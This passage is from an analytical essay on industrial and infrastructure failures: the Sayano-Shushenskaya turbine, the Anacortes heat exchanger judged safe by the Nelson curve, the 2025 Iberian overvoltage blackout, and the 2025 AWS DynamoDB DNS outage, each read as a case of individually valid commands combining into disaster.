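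The load-sharing system's commands were correct by its own rules, which allowed a turbine to run in the rough band when the grid needed power. Running there was only "not recommended." An operator might read that as a reason to choose another turbine, but a program can apply it only if it is coded as a firm limit or as a penalty to compare against other options.

Running Unit 2 at all violated the station's own standard. The station had a numerical limit, which the turbine had exceeded for weeks, whereas at Longford no current procedure covered the dangerous restart. The failure was that exceeding the limit did not stop the turbine or prevent anyone from starting it.

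On 24 December 2014, a court in the nearby town of Sayanogorsk convicted seven of the station's managers and engineers. Russia's Investigative Committee had charged them with violating safety rules because staff had let Unit 2 run for a long time with unsatisfactory levels of vibration. The director and the chief engineer each received six years in prison, and two deputies received more than five years. Of the three employees responsible for monitoring equipment, two received suspended sentences and one received an amnesty.

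Rostekhnadzor had also blamed six senior officials, among them Anatoly Chubais, the former head of the national electricity company. He had approved the station's formal acceptance in 2000 without a full evaluation of how it had performed. Chubais accepted responsibility for what happened in the industry while he was in office. But he pointed out that the station had already been running for more than 20 years by then, and argued that shutting down equipment until there was money for maintenance would have been a catastrophe for Siberia. Neither he nor any other senior official was among the seven people convicted.

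Hamill complains that the legal investigations never explained the upward force or the destruction of Units 7 and 9. That is a fair criticism of their account of the cause, but it barely weakens the case against the managers. If the managers had kept Unit 2 out of service, its studs could not have failed under load, nor could its gates have slammed shut.

RusHydro replaced all ten turbines by the end of 2014. The new ones vibrate much less and have a narrower rough band. The rebuilt station also connects its vibration monitors to the protective system through three redundant channels, an arrangement that Fedorov and Petrenya describe as a world first for hydropower.

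## Anacortes, 2010: a heat exchanger judged safe by a wrong damage curve

Shortly after midnight on 2 April 2010, a heat exchanger tore open at the Tesoro oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and released hydrogen and naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, at more than 260°C (500°F). The mixture probably caught fire as soon as it met the air, and seven workers died. Unlike the turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya, which had exceeded its vibration limit for weeks, the steel that broke had probably stayed within its limit, but the limit for that kind of damage was wrong.

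The fullest account is *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The exchanger was part of a unit that removed sulphur from naphtha by heating it with hydrogen over a catalyst. Six exchangers, in two parallel banks of three, used the hot stream leaving the reactor to warm the stream going in. Deposits in the tubes reduced the heat transfer, so about every six months operators took one bank out of service, cleaned it and restarted it while the other kept running. On the night of the accident, they were restarting exchangers A, B and C when E, the middle exchanger of the running bank, ruptured.

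### How hydrogen weakens hot steel

At high temperature, some hydrogen molecules split at the surface of the steel into single atoms, which are small enough to move into the metal. There they react with iron carbide, the compound that gives the steel much of its strength:

Fe₃C + 4H → 3Fe + CH₄

The product, methane, is too large a molecule to escape the metal. Its pressure rises until it opens tiny fissures, which join into cracks. Engineers call this high-temperature hydrogen attack.

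The damage in exchanger E was only beside the welds, where welding leaves stress in the metal. Controlled reheating after welding relieves much of that stress, but the American boiler code did not require it for E, and the manufacturer had not done it. Exchanger B, which had the same design and nearly the same history, never ruptured, but investigators found a crack in it that ran more than halfway round the shell and more than a third of the way through the wall.

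Inspectors can easily miss the early fissures, which are microscopic and may occupy only a small area. By the time the cracks are easy to find, the vessel may be close to failing. Tesoro's own investigation, *Naphtha Hydrotreater E-6600E Failure* (2011), reports that even after the accident, ultrasonic and magnetic tests on E found cracks but did not identify the cause. A laboratory identified hydrogen attack only after cutting up the shell and examining it under a microscope.

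### The Nelson curve and the decisions that relied on it

In 1949 George Nelson drew a chart of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that hydrogen exerts. Each type of steel had a line, and engineers considered the steel safe from hydrogen attack at any point below its line. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published the chart in 1970 in its guidance document RP 941.

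Nelson based the lines on what plants had reported, and nobody found his original data after he died. API moved the lines over the years as companies reported new failures. On API's form, companies gave an average and a maximum temperature but only one figure for hydrogen pressure, although a vessel may run under a wide range of conditions for decades. A chart made this way also lags behind the damage, because if a steel takes 30 years to crack, operators of 15-year-old plants will report it as sound.

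The curve first affected exchanger E when the designers chose its material. They expected the hot stream to enter at 262°C (504°F) with a hydrogen pressure of 20 bar. Those conditions were below the curve's line for carbon steel, so they used carbon steel instead of a more resistant chromium alloy. They lined the hottest of the shell's four sections with stainless steel to prevent a different kind of corrosion.

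Inspection depended on the curve too. In a 1990 review, Shell, which then owned the refinery, stated that carbon steel operating more than 14°C (25°F) below the curve never needed an inspection for hydrogen attack, and that steel operating any closer needed one every two or three years. Reviews in 1999, 2003 and 2008 also judged E by the curve, and none recommended inspecting it. All of them relied mainly on design temperatures and described the stainless lining as covering the whole shell. In 38 years of service, nobody inspected E for hydrogen attack.

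The refinery's rule for recording temperatures was circular. It required accurate records only for equipment running within 14°C of the damage curve, but nobody could tell which equipment that was without a thermometer, and there were no thermometers between the exchangers in a bank.

Meanwhile the unit's capacity rose from 24,800 barrels a day in 1972 to more than 40,000. When Shell reviewed a project in 1995 that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers, it did not consider hydrogen attack. The refinery's hazard reviewers assumed that the designers had chosen the right materials and that corrosion could not cause a leak in any vessel covered by the inspection programme. As at Longford, they were relying on another check, but the inspectors had left hydrogen attack in E out of their programme because of the curve. A new hazard review 38 days before the accident did not identify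 the danger to E's shell.

### The evidence that the curve was wrong

Nobody had measured the temperatures inside the banks, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimated them with a computer simulation. The Board modelled ten days between 2007 and 2010 and assumed that 55 per cent of the fouling was in the hottest exchanger of each bank, 32.5 per cent in the middle one and 12.5 per cent in the coolest. It then adjusted the total fouling until the calculated temperatures at the ends of the banks matched the measured ones, with an average error of 2.5 per cent.

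| Part of exchanger E | Estimated conditions | Hydrogen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest section, lined with stainless steel | At times above the curve | None found |
| Weld next to that section, where the shell broke | Just below the curve | Extensive |
| Coolest weld with damage | 39 to 67°C (70 to 120°F) below the curve | Present |

The lining probably protected the hottest section, so the evidence against the curve comes from the other two rows. The last row is the stronger evidence, because that weld would be above the curve only if the simulation had underestimated its temperature by at least 39°C.

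Tesoro's investigators were less certain. They could not tell whether E had run above or below the curve, and they decided against a simulation because it would need too many assumptions. Their doubts are reasonable, since the Board's estimates cover only the last three years of a 38-year life. Tesoro also found an incomplete record of the reactor reaching 621°C (1,150°F) in March 1988, probably for a short time. Some of the damage could therefore date from hotter periods that the Board did not model.

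Incidents at other refineries are also evidence against the curve. The Board counted at least eight recent refinery incidents with reported damage below the carbon steel line, at ExxonMobil, Valero, Shell and ConocoPhillips among others. Tesoro's report describes similar cases, all of which involved carbon steel, welds that had not been heat-treated, and fissures beside the welds.

Workers who measured the shell thickness of B and E with ultrasound also had to record the surface temperature, because heat affects the result. Nine of their 232 temperature readings were between 272 and 296°C, above the design figure of 262°C. The workers passed on only the corrected thickness, and Tesoro found no evidence that the engineers who assessed hydrogen attack could have seen the temperatures.

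### A routine restart

Operators brought the clean bank back by opening large valves by hand, a little at a time, which made the temperature difficult to control. In the three minutes before the rupture, the stream leaving the tubes of the running bank warmed by about 42°C. Earlier restarts had caused similar changes, and in August 2009 the same bank had warmed by 56°C in four minutes without breaking. Exchanger E stayed within its pressure and temperature limits on the night of the accident, and neither investigation blamed the operators for the rupture.

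The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the extra stress from the restart the most likely reason the heat exchanger failed when it did. Tesoro could not establish whether the stress had increased or a crack had grown long enough to fail under ordinary stress. In either case, the steel could no longer withstand an operation it had withstood many times before.

Cleaning one bank at a time was harder on the exchangers than shutting down the whole unit. Tesoro's investigators found records of joints leaking after single-bank restarts but none after full restarts, which warmed the metal more gradually. Those leaks also help to explain the number of deaths. The written procedure called for one operator outside, but seven people were there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says supervisors regularly brought in extra workers to turn the stiff valves and hold steam hoses ready for leaks and fires.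 Tesoro's report instead suggests that they were there for training. In *CSB Responses to Public Comments on Tesoro Draft Report*, the Board answered a similar comment by saying there was not enough evidence of a training exercise. This dispute does not affect the explanation of why the exchanger broke.

In its public response to the Board's draft, Tesoro acknowledged the investigators' efforts "despite the significant and successive turnover" at the agency (Seba, 2014, reporting for Reuters).

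### From a fixed line to a service life

The Board asked API to prohibit carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 204°C (400°F) and the hydrogen pressure exceeds 3.4 bar. Chris Wozaniak of the engineering company Honeywell UOP explains API's response in a discussion published by AFPM, a refining trade association. In the eighth edition of RP 941, published in 2016, API instead added a lower curve for carbon steel with untreated welds and kept the old curve for carbon steel with heat-treated welds. RP 941 therefore still allows carbon steel with heat-treated welds under some conditions that the Board wanted to rule out. Even so, the trade journal Inspectioneering (2018) called the change the most significant revision of the curves in 20 years.

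The new curve still did not account for how long equipment had been in service. Sutton, in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, reports that carbon steel with average properties would fail after about 20 years at the conditions marked by the 2016 lines. Older equipment can therefore be in danger even below the line. Sutton's firm helped to develop the replacement curves and sells assessments based on them. By 2026 API's committee had voted on a ninth edition with separate design curves for different lengths of service, and Sutton expected publication that year. Those curves are meant for choosing materials for new equipment. API's separate standard for judging equipment already in use has no method yet for hydrogen attack.

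If engineers include time, they can calculate a damage sum for hydrogen attack as they do for fatigue, using years spent in each condition instead of cycles.

Suppose an exchanger's steel would last 20 years at the temperatures it reaches when the tubes are fouled and 80 years at the cooler temperatures after cleaning. If it spends half its time in each condition, it uses up 0.5/20 + 0.5/80, or about 0.031, of its life each year and is expected to fail after 32 years. If more frequent cleaning cut the fouled share to a quarter, the expected life would rise to about 46 years, but the exchanger would also go through more restarts. The cleaning schedule therefore affects both the strength of the steel and the number of shocks it undergoes. An engineer using a fixed line would miss both effects, because the exchanger would pass every year, however old it was, as long as both conditions were below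 the line.

### Why a joint check would have passed

At Longford and Sayano-Shushenskaya, a controller with the right measurement could have recognised the danger. Suppose a program at Anacortes had checked all the commands together, including the feed rate, hydrogen pressure, cleaning schedule and restart, and had perfectly predicted the temperature at each weld. If the Board's estimates are right, the program would still have approved the commands, because all the damaged welds were below the Nelson curve. It would have made the same mistake as the joint check that relied on the bracket's overstated fatigue life.

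Accurate temperatures might still have helped by prompting an inspection. They would have shown the lined section above the curve at times, and probably the weld beside it within 14°C of the curve. The refinery's own rules called for an inspection in either case. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made a similar argument to a commenter, Mark George, who saw a contradiction in blaming both the curve and the missing measurements. But an inspection could have missed the fissures, and the coolest damaged weld was too far below the curve to trigger one, even with the wider margin of 28°C (50°F) that engineers proposed at a conference three months after the accident.

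A correct limit would have been more useful than correct temperatures. Under the Board's proposed limit, the designers could have rejected carbon steel in 1971 from the design figures alone, since even the exchanger's outlet was supposed to run at 207°C. However, the Board chose that limit with hindsight.

Judging the exchanger by the curve was normal industry practice at the time. Using design temperatures was harder to justify, because everyone knew the equipment became fouled and the 1999 review had stated that controlling hydrogen attack required knowing the actual operating conditions. API's 2008 technical report on RP 941 also warned that users should not expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and that companies were running equipment closer to the curves to save money. To find out whether the curve was wrong, a refinery would have had to examine steel that the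 curve classed as safe, for instance by cutting up a retired exchanger. The inspection rules at Anacortes directed inspectors away from that steel.

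## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: calming one disturbance while voltage rose

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. In the half hour before, grid operators had twice calmed dangerous power swings with measures the French and Spanish operators had agreed in advance. The measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. The hidden state was the reserve left for holding voltage down, especially the part that could act within seconds.

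ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. Its slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describe the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage and attribute it to a combination of factors.

### Reactive power and voltage

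In an alternating-current grid, some equipment stores energy in a magnetic or electric field and returns it a few thousandths of a second later. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr). They measure active power, which drives motors and heats ovens, in megawatts. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. A surplus in one area raises the voltage there and a shortage lowers it. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage region by region.

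A long power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its wires act as a capacitor, which produces an amount that depends on the voltage, and the current flowing through its inductance absorbs an amount that depends on the load. The net production is roughly

Q = BV² − XP²/V²

where V is the voltage, P is the power the line carries, and B and X are constants of the line. A lightly loaded line therefore produces more than it absorbs and pushes the voltage up.

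The example is an invented 400 kV line that produces 60 MVAr and has a reactance X of 30 ohms. The table shows what happens when operators connect a second, identical line beside it, reduce the power transfer, or do both.

| Lines in service | Total transfer (MW) | Produced (MVAr) | Absorbed (MVAr) | Net (MVAr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 60 | 188 | −128 |
| One | 800 | 60 | 120 | −60 |
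| Two | 1,000 | 120 | 94 | +26 |
| Two | 800 | 120 | 60 | +60 |

Connecting the line adds 154 MVAr to the surplus and reducing the transfer adds 68. Together they add 188, less than the sum of 222. Adding the separate effects would therefore slightly overstate the danger here, whereas it hid the danger in the case of the bracket and its two optimisers. A simple joint check could have worked if it compared the total with the available reserve.

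A shunt reactor is a large coil that operators connect between a line and the ground to absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. It is either on or off. Other equipment, such as the voltage regulator on a large generator or a STATCOM, an electronic device built to control voltage, adjusts continuously and responds within a fraction of a second.

Spain had little of this fast equipment. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the country had one STATCOM, and the two direct-current converters that could help were in the north. In the centre and south, fast voltage control came only from large conventional generators. Operators switched most of the reactors by hand and also kept some lines out of service to hold voltage down.

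Wind and solar plants did not control voltage. Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their active power. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for every megawatt it generates. If its output falls, it absorbs less, even when the voltage is already too high. EPRI notes that almost all grids with a large share of renewables gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

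### The days and hours before

A warning came six days before the blackout, just before 19:00 on 22 April, when voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes. It passed 440 kV in places, and some customers' protection equipment disconnected them. Two days later, voltage in the same region fell by a similar amount just as fast.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had scheduled a generator in Andalusia to help control voltage throughout 28 April, but its owner declared it unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, according to ESIG's slides on the panel's earlier factual report, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). After security assessments in the morning, Red Eléctrica concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. As a result, fewer large generators were controlling voltage than at any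 other time that year.

Voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning, and switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two voltage setpoints on a direct-current link. EPRI points out that the programs operators use to test the effect of such actions typically run every five or ten minutes, so when commands come in quick succession, the results can describe a grid that has already changed.

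### Half an hour of commands

The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08. Power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung 0.63 times a second, and the panel later traced the cause to a power-electronic converter in southern Spain. The second oscillation, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, about 0.2 swings a second, and involved the whole continent. In this familiar pattern, which can split the grid if it grows, generators at the edges of the European grid speed up slightly while those in the centre slow down, and then the reverse.

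The French and Spanish operators followed their common protocol, which included three kinds of command:

1. They connected lines inside Spain. This tied the generators more closely together, which helps to damp a swing. It also added the reactive power that those lines produce and spread the load more thinly over the others. Some were lines that operators had switched off earlier to keep voltage down.
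2. They cut exports to France, by 800 MW after the first oscillation and 500 MW after the second. Lines carrying less power absorb less reactive power.
3. They switched the direct-current link with France to constant power. It normally imitates an ordinary line, so the power it carries changes with conditions at its two ends. The operators had adopted this measure after an oscillation in December 2016.

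To export less, Spain had to generate less. Most of its conventional plants were already close to their minimum output and were needed for voltage control, so renewable plants made the reduction. Because their power factor was fixed, they also absorbed less reactive power. If they made the whole 1,300 MW cut at a power factor of 0.98, they stopped absorbing about 264 MVAr. This is an upper estimate because some plants ran closer to a power factor of 1, where they absorb almost no reactive power.

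The last contributing factor was the use of reactors. Voltage dipped during the oscillations, so operators disconnected reactors to raise it. When the oscillations ended, the voltage rose and operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand. They had begun to do so, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

Albustami and Taha (2025) simulated the effect of such commands in *The Iberian Blackout*. In four standard test grids, connecting a line or cutting exports never caused a plant to disconnect, and an export cut used at most 7 per cent of any plant's remaining voltage margin. In a larger model built to resemble the Spanish situation, a series of operator actions like those taken on 28 April raised the voltage at the most exposed plant by the equivalent of 4 to 7 kV on a 400 kV line. If that plant started 4 kV below its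 disconnection point, the commands alone took it past that point.

ENTSO-E and EPRI partly disagree about whether the damping measures worked. ENTSO-E calls them successful, and both oscillations did stop. EPRI objects that the swings kept returning during the morning, so the operators were treating symptoms. It adds that the damping ratio, which measures how quickly a swing dies away, was close to zero, when good practice is at least 5 per cent. But EPRI measured the ratio during the oscillations, when it is bound to be low, so it is little evidence of whether the measures worked. EPRI's point about causes is stronger, because the first oscillation came from a faulty interaction at one converter, which a protocol designed for natural swings between regions could not remove.

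### The last 90 seconds

At 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kV, under Spain's limit of 435 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's account of what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller ones lose 208 MW; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
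| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Some of the first cuts in output were probably responses to electricity market prices. Solar and wind plants in Spain often reduced their output when the price turned negative, and Spain set no general limit on how fast they could do this. For plants operating at a fixed power factor of 0.98, a 500 MW cut also removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption, as much as switching off a large shunt reactor.

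The transformer at Granada and the plants behind it had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When the transformer disconnected, that absorption stopped and the voltage rose further, which caused other plants to disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power too. Engineers call this an overvoltage cascade.

How far a cascade spreads depends on how close together the disconnection thresholds are. Suppose that each plant that disconnects raises the voltage at the others by 2 kV, and that four plants disconnect at 440, 441, 443 and 445 kV. When the voltage reaches 440 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 442 kV, which disconnects the second. The voltage then rises to 444 kV, which disconnects the third, and to 446 kV, which disconnects the fourth. If the thresholds were 440, 443, 446 and 449 kV, only the first plant would disconnect.

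Spain had left very little room for such a rise. Portugal and most of Europe keep their 400 kV networks below 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The grid could therefore be within its limit while older plants were entitled to disconnect if the voltage rose any further.

The control room often does not measure the voltage that a relay acts on. At Granada, the 400 kV side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, but the relay that acted was measuring the 220 kV side. The ratio between the two voltages depends on the transformer's tap setting, which is either fixed or changes in slow steps. Granada's tap was fixed, and the voltage on the 220 kV side was higher relative to its normal value than the voltage on the 400 kV side. Automatic tap changers would not necessarily have helped,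 because they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step.

### Why shedding load did not help

The loss of generation also lowered the frequency, and automatic systems in both countries disconnected pumps and then customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. These systems worked as designed, but disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which then absorb less reactive power, and this tends to raise the voltage. In Albustami and Taha's simulation, shedding load raised the voltage at the plants to 31 per cent above normal, and the ten plants still running then disconnected.

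The direct-current link, which had earlier been switched to constant power, went on exporting to France for three seconds after the other lines had opened, although Spain was already short of generation. In its usual mode the link would probably have reduced its exports, but by then a reduction was unlikely to save the grid.

In the panel's simulations, Spain's grid would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's even with more inertia, which critics of renewables often say is lacking. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy rotating machines, and it slows changes in frequency. More reserve for absorbing reactive power, however, could have prevented the cascade.

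### What remains unexplained

WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some plants disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault records. Many clocks were also too far out of sync to establish the exact order of events. Enlit World reports that the reasons for the disconnection of 208 MW of small plants and the 317 MW rise in demand are unknown, although rooftop solar panels that switched off automatically probably account for part of the rise.

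A larger problem is the speed of the voltage rise. Near Granada, the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but according to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models reproduce only 3 or 4 kV of this. So the known causes explain the direction of the change much better than its size.

Albustami and Taha's own model gives some idea of which conditions a collapse requires. They removed one condition at a time and counted how many of the model's 26 large renewable plants disconnected before the region separated from the rest of the grid. The most exposed plant starts about 4 kV below its threshold.

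| Change to the model | Plants disconnected before separation | Separation, seconds after 12:32:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19 |
| Renewable output does not fall | 0 | none |
| Plants control voltage | 0 | none |
| Absorption continues after a plant disconnects | 6 | 55 |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84 |
| Starting margin of about 12 kV | 4 | 59 |

Either steady output or plants that control voltage is enough to prevent the separation. With the other changes, a growing oscillation separates the region later. The region then collapses, except in the case without overvoltage relays, where it survives on its own. The model is not a copy of the Spanish grid. Its voltage rises more slowly than the real grid's did, and it loses generation faster once the cascade begins. It supports the panel's view that several conditions had to coincide, but it cannot show how much each contributed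 to the actual blackout.

### Which commands met the rules

The commands fall into two groups, because some of the most damaging ones may have broken the rules.

| Command | Standard that applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect lines, cut exports, hold the link at constant power | Franco-Spanish protocol and voltage limits | Met |
| Disconnect reactors when voltage was low | Voltage limits | Met |
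| Run without a replacement for the Andalusian unit | Red Eléctrica's security assessment | Passed, but the adequacy of the assessment is disputed |
| Reduce renewable output quickly | Fixed power factor, no general limit on speed | Met, as far as anyone has shown |
| Set the reactive power of conventional plants | Reference values in procedure P.O. 7.4 | Several plants diverged |
| Disconnect plants on overvoltage | Duty to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV | Many settings diverged |
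| Shed load at low frequency | National defence plans | Met |

The rule for conventional plants was loose. Under P.O. 7.4, a plant was counted as having provided the service if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the requirement. The procedure did not specify how fast a plant had to respond, and Red Eléctrica calculated the reference values only afterwards. On the morning of 28 April, several plants met the requirement in less than 75 per cent of samples. The panel did not call this a breach, since some plants may have had exemptions. Missing the target had no financial consequence.

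The overvoltage relays' actions are harder to justify. Some relays had thresholds below the voltage at which the plant was supposed to stay connected, and some acted at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. At Badajoz, the last readings before the disconnection were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just inside the limit. They came from a slow measuring system while the voltage was rising quickly, so they do not prove that the plants disconnected too early. The evidence against the Granada relay is stronger, because 417.9 kV was far below any threshold at the grid connection. But that relay protected equipment on the lower-voltage side, where the voltage may have been too high. Its command was locally correct by its own check. The fault was in the relay setting, the tap chosen, or the lack of a rule linking the two.

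None of this counted as an incident on Europe's official scale for grid incidents until the first plants disconnected. An extract from the final report in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), states that the oscillations met none of the scale's criteria. Even the overvoltage that led to the blackout did not count as an incident in Spain, because voltage was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30 seconds.

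### The dispute over responsibility

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica published separate reports in the same week of June 2025. The government's committee blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few plants to control voltage, and blamed plants that were supposed to provide the service for not absorbing enough reactive power. In *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, Sanchez Molina (2025) found that the panel's factual report of October 2025 fundamentally agreed with the government's account.

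Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that cumulative circumstances had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element. It began its analysis at noon and considered earlier events insignificant. The criterion is a weak defence. Although it covers only one loss at a time, and so could not have covered the whole sequence, the disconnection at Granada was a single loss of moderate size, and 19 seconds passed before the next large one. A grid with an adequate reserve should have survived it, even with voltage already rising.

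The generating companies' position is easiest to find in EPRI's review, which Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest, paid for. EPRI finished the review before the panel's final report and states that it does not assign blame, but most of its criticisms concern the operator's side: the missing replacement, heavy use of manual switching, and the failure to explain why nobody started hydroelectric units, which can start quickly and control voltage. It calls the plants' alleged failure to absorb enough reactive power disputed. EPRI also shows that the trouble started well before noon, which is a fair objection to Red Eléctrica's choice of starting point.

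The panel's members came from grid operators and regulators, including Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator. None represented the generators, so the panel's neutrality is open to question, although experts from two unaffected operators led it. It still criticized both sides, faulting manual reactors and Spain's wide voltage range as well as the plants' settings. It left the question of liability to the national authorities.

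More reactive reserve could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica could have provided it by scheduling another plant or connecting more reactors earlier, and the plants already running could have provided it by absorbing more reactive power. Both failures reduced the same margin, so this finding doesn't settle who was responsible. The evidence supports dividing responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the plants and the regulators who wrote the rules, but it doesn't show exactly how much belongs to each.

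Public argument focused on renewable energy instead. The government denied that Spain's reliance on renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. He was right about the technology, since modern solar and wind plants can control voltage, but Spain had connected them without requiring them to do so, and that was a large part of the problem. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by British energy researchers, lists this decision among the key failures and concludes that conditions that day were challenging but should have been manageable.

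### Recommendations and what has changed

The panel made 22 recommendations, by pv magazine's count. Several would remove a condition that was necessary for the cascade. The panel said renewable plants should control voltage wherever possible, and rapid changes in their output should be smoother. Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a gap of at least 15 kV below the disconnection thresholds. Reactors should switch automatically. Grid operators should check the protection settings of power stations and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, to find wrong settings before a crisis. Defence plans should respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to low frequency.

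The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. Spain had begun to change its rules before the recommendations appeared. In June 2025 the regulator approved a new version of P.O. 7.4 that lets renewable plants control voltage, although existing plants need time to qualify and adapt their controls.

The reserve missing in the blackout was fast voltage control. Control rooms still have no tool that shows how much of it they need, according to *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, November 2026). Existing programs check the voltage after it has settled and ignore the relay settings at power stations. The paper's proposed method compares how quickly each relay would disconnect its plant with how quickly each voltage-control device could bring the voltage down.

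The reserve needed depends heavily on the relays' delay. In one test grid, when relays waited 0.16 seconds, preventing every disconnection took 48 MVAr of extra absorption from the plants themselves. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, even 300 MVAr from STATCOMs failed to prevent disconnections in one case. Across 108 simulated events in four grids, Albustami and colleagues counted 1,363 disconnections without their corrective commands and none with them, during the two seconds they examined. Those results assume that relays reset as soon as the voltage falls below the threshold. Many real relays reset only when it has fallen about 2 per cent further, which can change the reserve needed as much as the delay does. An operator would therefore have to know each relay's exact settings, which even the panel struggled to obtain for many plants in Spain.

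## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: two programs and an outdated check

Late on 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, deleted the network addresses of one of the company's main databases while they were in use. The failure began in AWS's largest region, a group of data centres in northern Virginia, and most services took more than 14 hours to recover. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) lists Signal, Snapchat and Amazon.com among the thousands of sites and apps that crashed or slowed down. *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* (Entropic Thoughts), a hazard analysis by an outsider, cites estimates of up to $600 million in insured losses.

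The hidden state was which set of addresses was in use when the deletion happened. This information was recorded, unlike many of the relay settings in Spain, but the program did not use it.

### How the addresses reached the public record

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates a name into the numerical address a computer connects to. Jacobson (2025), in *What is DNS?*, compares it to a phone book and points out that the affected servers were still running, but other computers couldn't find them by name.

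The database, DynamoDB, has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which distribute requests among its servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs control which load balancers the name leads to. A planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones to use and the share of traffic for each. An enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the enactor run independently in separate zones of the region, so the others can continue if one fails.

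Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave a more detailed account at an Amazon conference that December, and Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An enactor builds a complete set of records for the new plan, then changes a single record, the alias, to point the public name to the new set. It keeps recent sets in case operators need to go back to one, and deletes much older ones so that the records don't pile up.

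### The sequence

The plan numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Enactor | Action | Rule it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Checks plan 110 | The plan must be newer than the one in force, and it is |
| 2 | First | Waits and retries | Only one enactor may change an address at a time |
| 3 | Second | Checks and applies plan 145 | The plan must be newer than the one in force, and it is |
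| 4 | Second | Starts its clean-up | Clean up after applying a plan |
| 5 | First | Applies plan 110 | The plan passed its check in step 1 |
| 6 | Second | Deletes plan 110 | Delete plans much older than the one just applied |

At 23:48 Pacific time, step 6 left the database's name with no addresses, although each command was correct on its own. The loss would not have happened if the first enactor had made its check later, just before step 5, because it would have found plan 145 in force and discarded plan 110.

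The delay in step 2 came from a lock, a temporary exclusive right to change an address. An enactor that fails to get the lock waits before trying again, and this one failed several times in a row. If an enactor has a 50% chance of failing each time, it will fail every time in about one in 1,000 sets of ten attempts, which is not very rare for a system that runs constantly in every region. The designers had expected an enactor to occasionally apply a slightly old plan, which a newer plan would soon replace, but not one so old that the clean-up would delete it.

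The planner contributed by writing new plans during the delay. Suppose the clean-up keeps the latest 30 plans. If the planner writes one plan a minute, a delayed enactor has 30 minutes before its plan is old enough to delete, but at three a minute it has 10. Howard said most new plans added capacity or shifted traffic, which didn't need to happen quickly, and that with fewer plans the fault would never have appeared.

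### A check separated from the action it protects

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A program confirms that an action is safe, something changes, and the program acts on the old result. The fault is hard to find by testing because most sequences of events are harmless.

In a simplified version, the first enactor checks and then writes, while the second checks, writes and then deletes. If each keeps its own steps in order, the steps can interleave in ten ways.

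| Order of events | Number of ways | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First enactor writes before the second writes | 3 | The newer plan replaces the older one |
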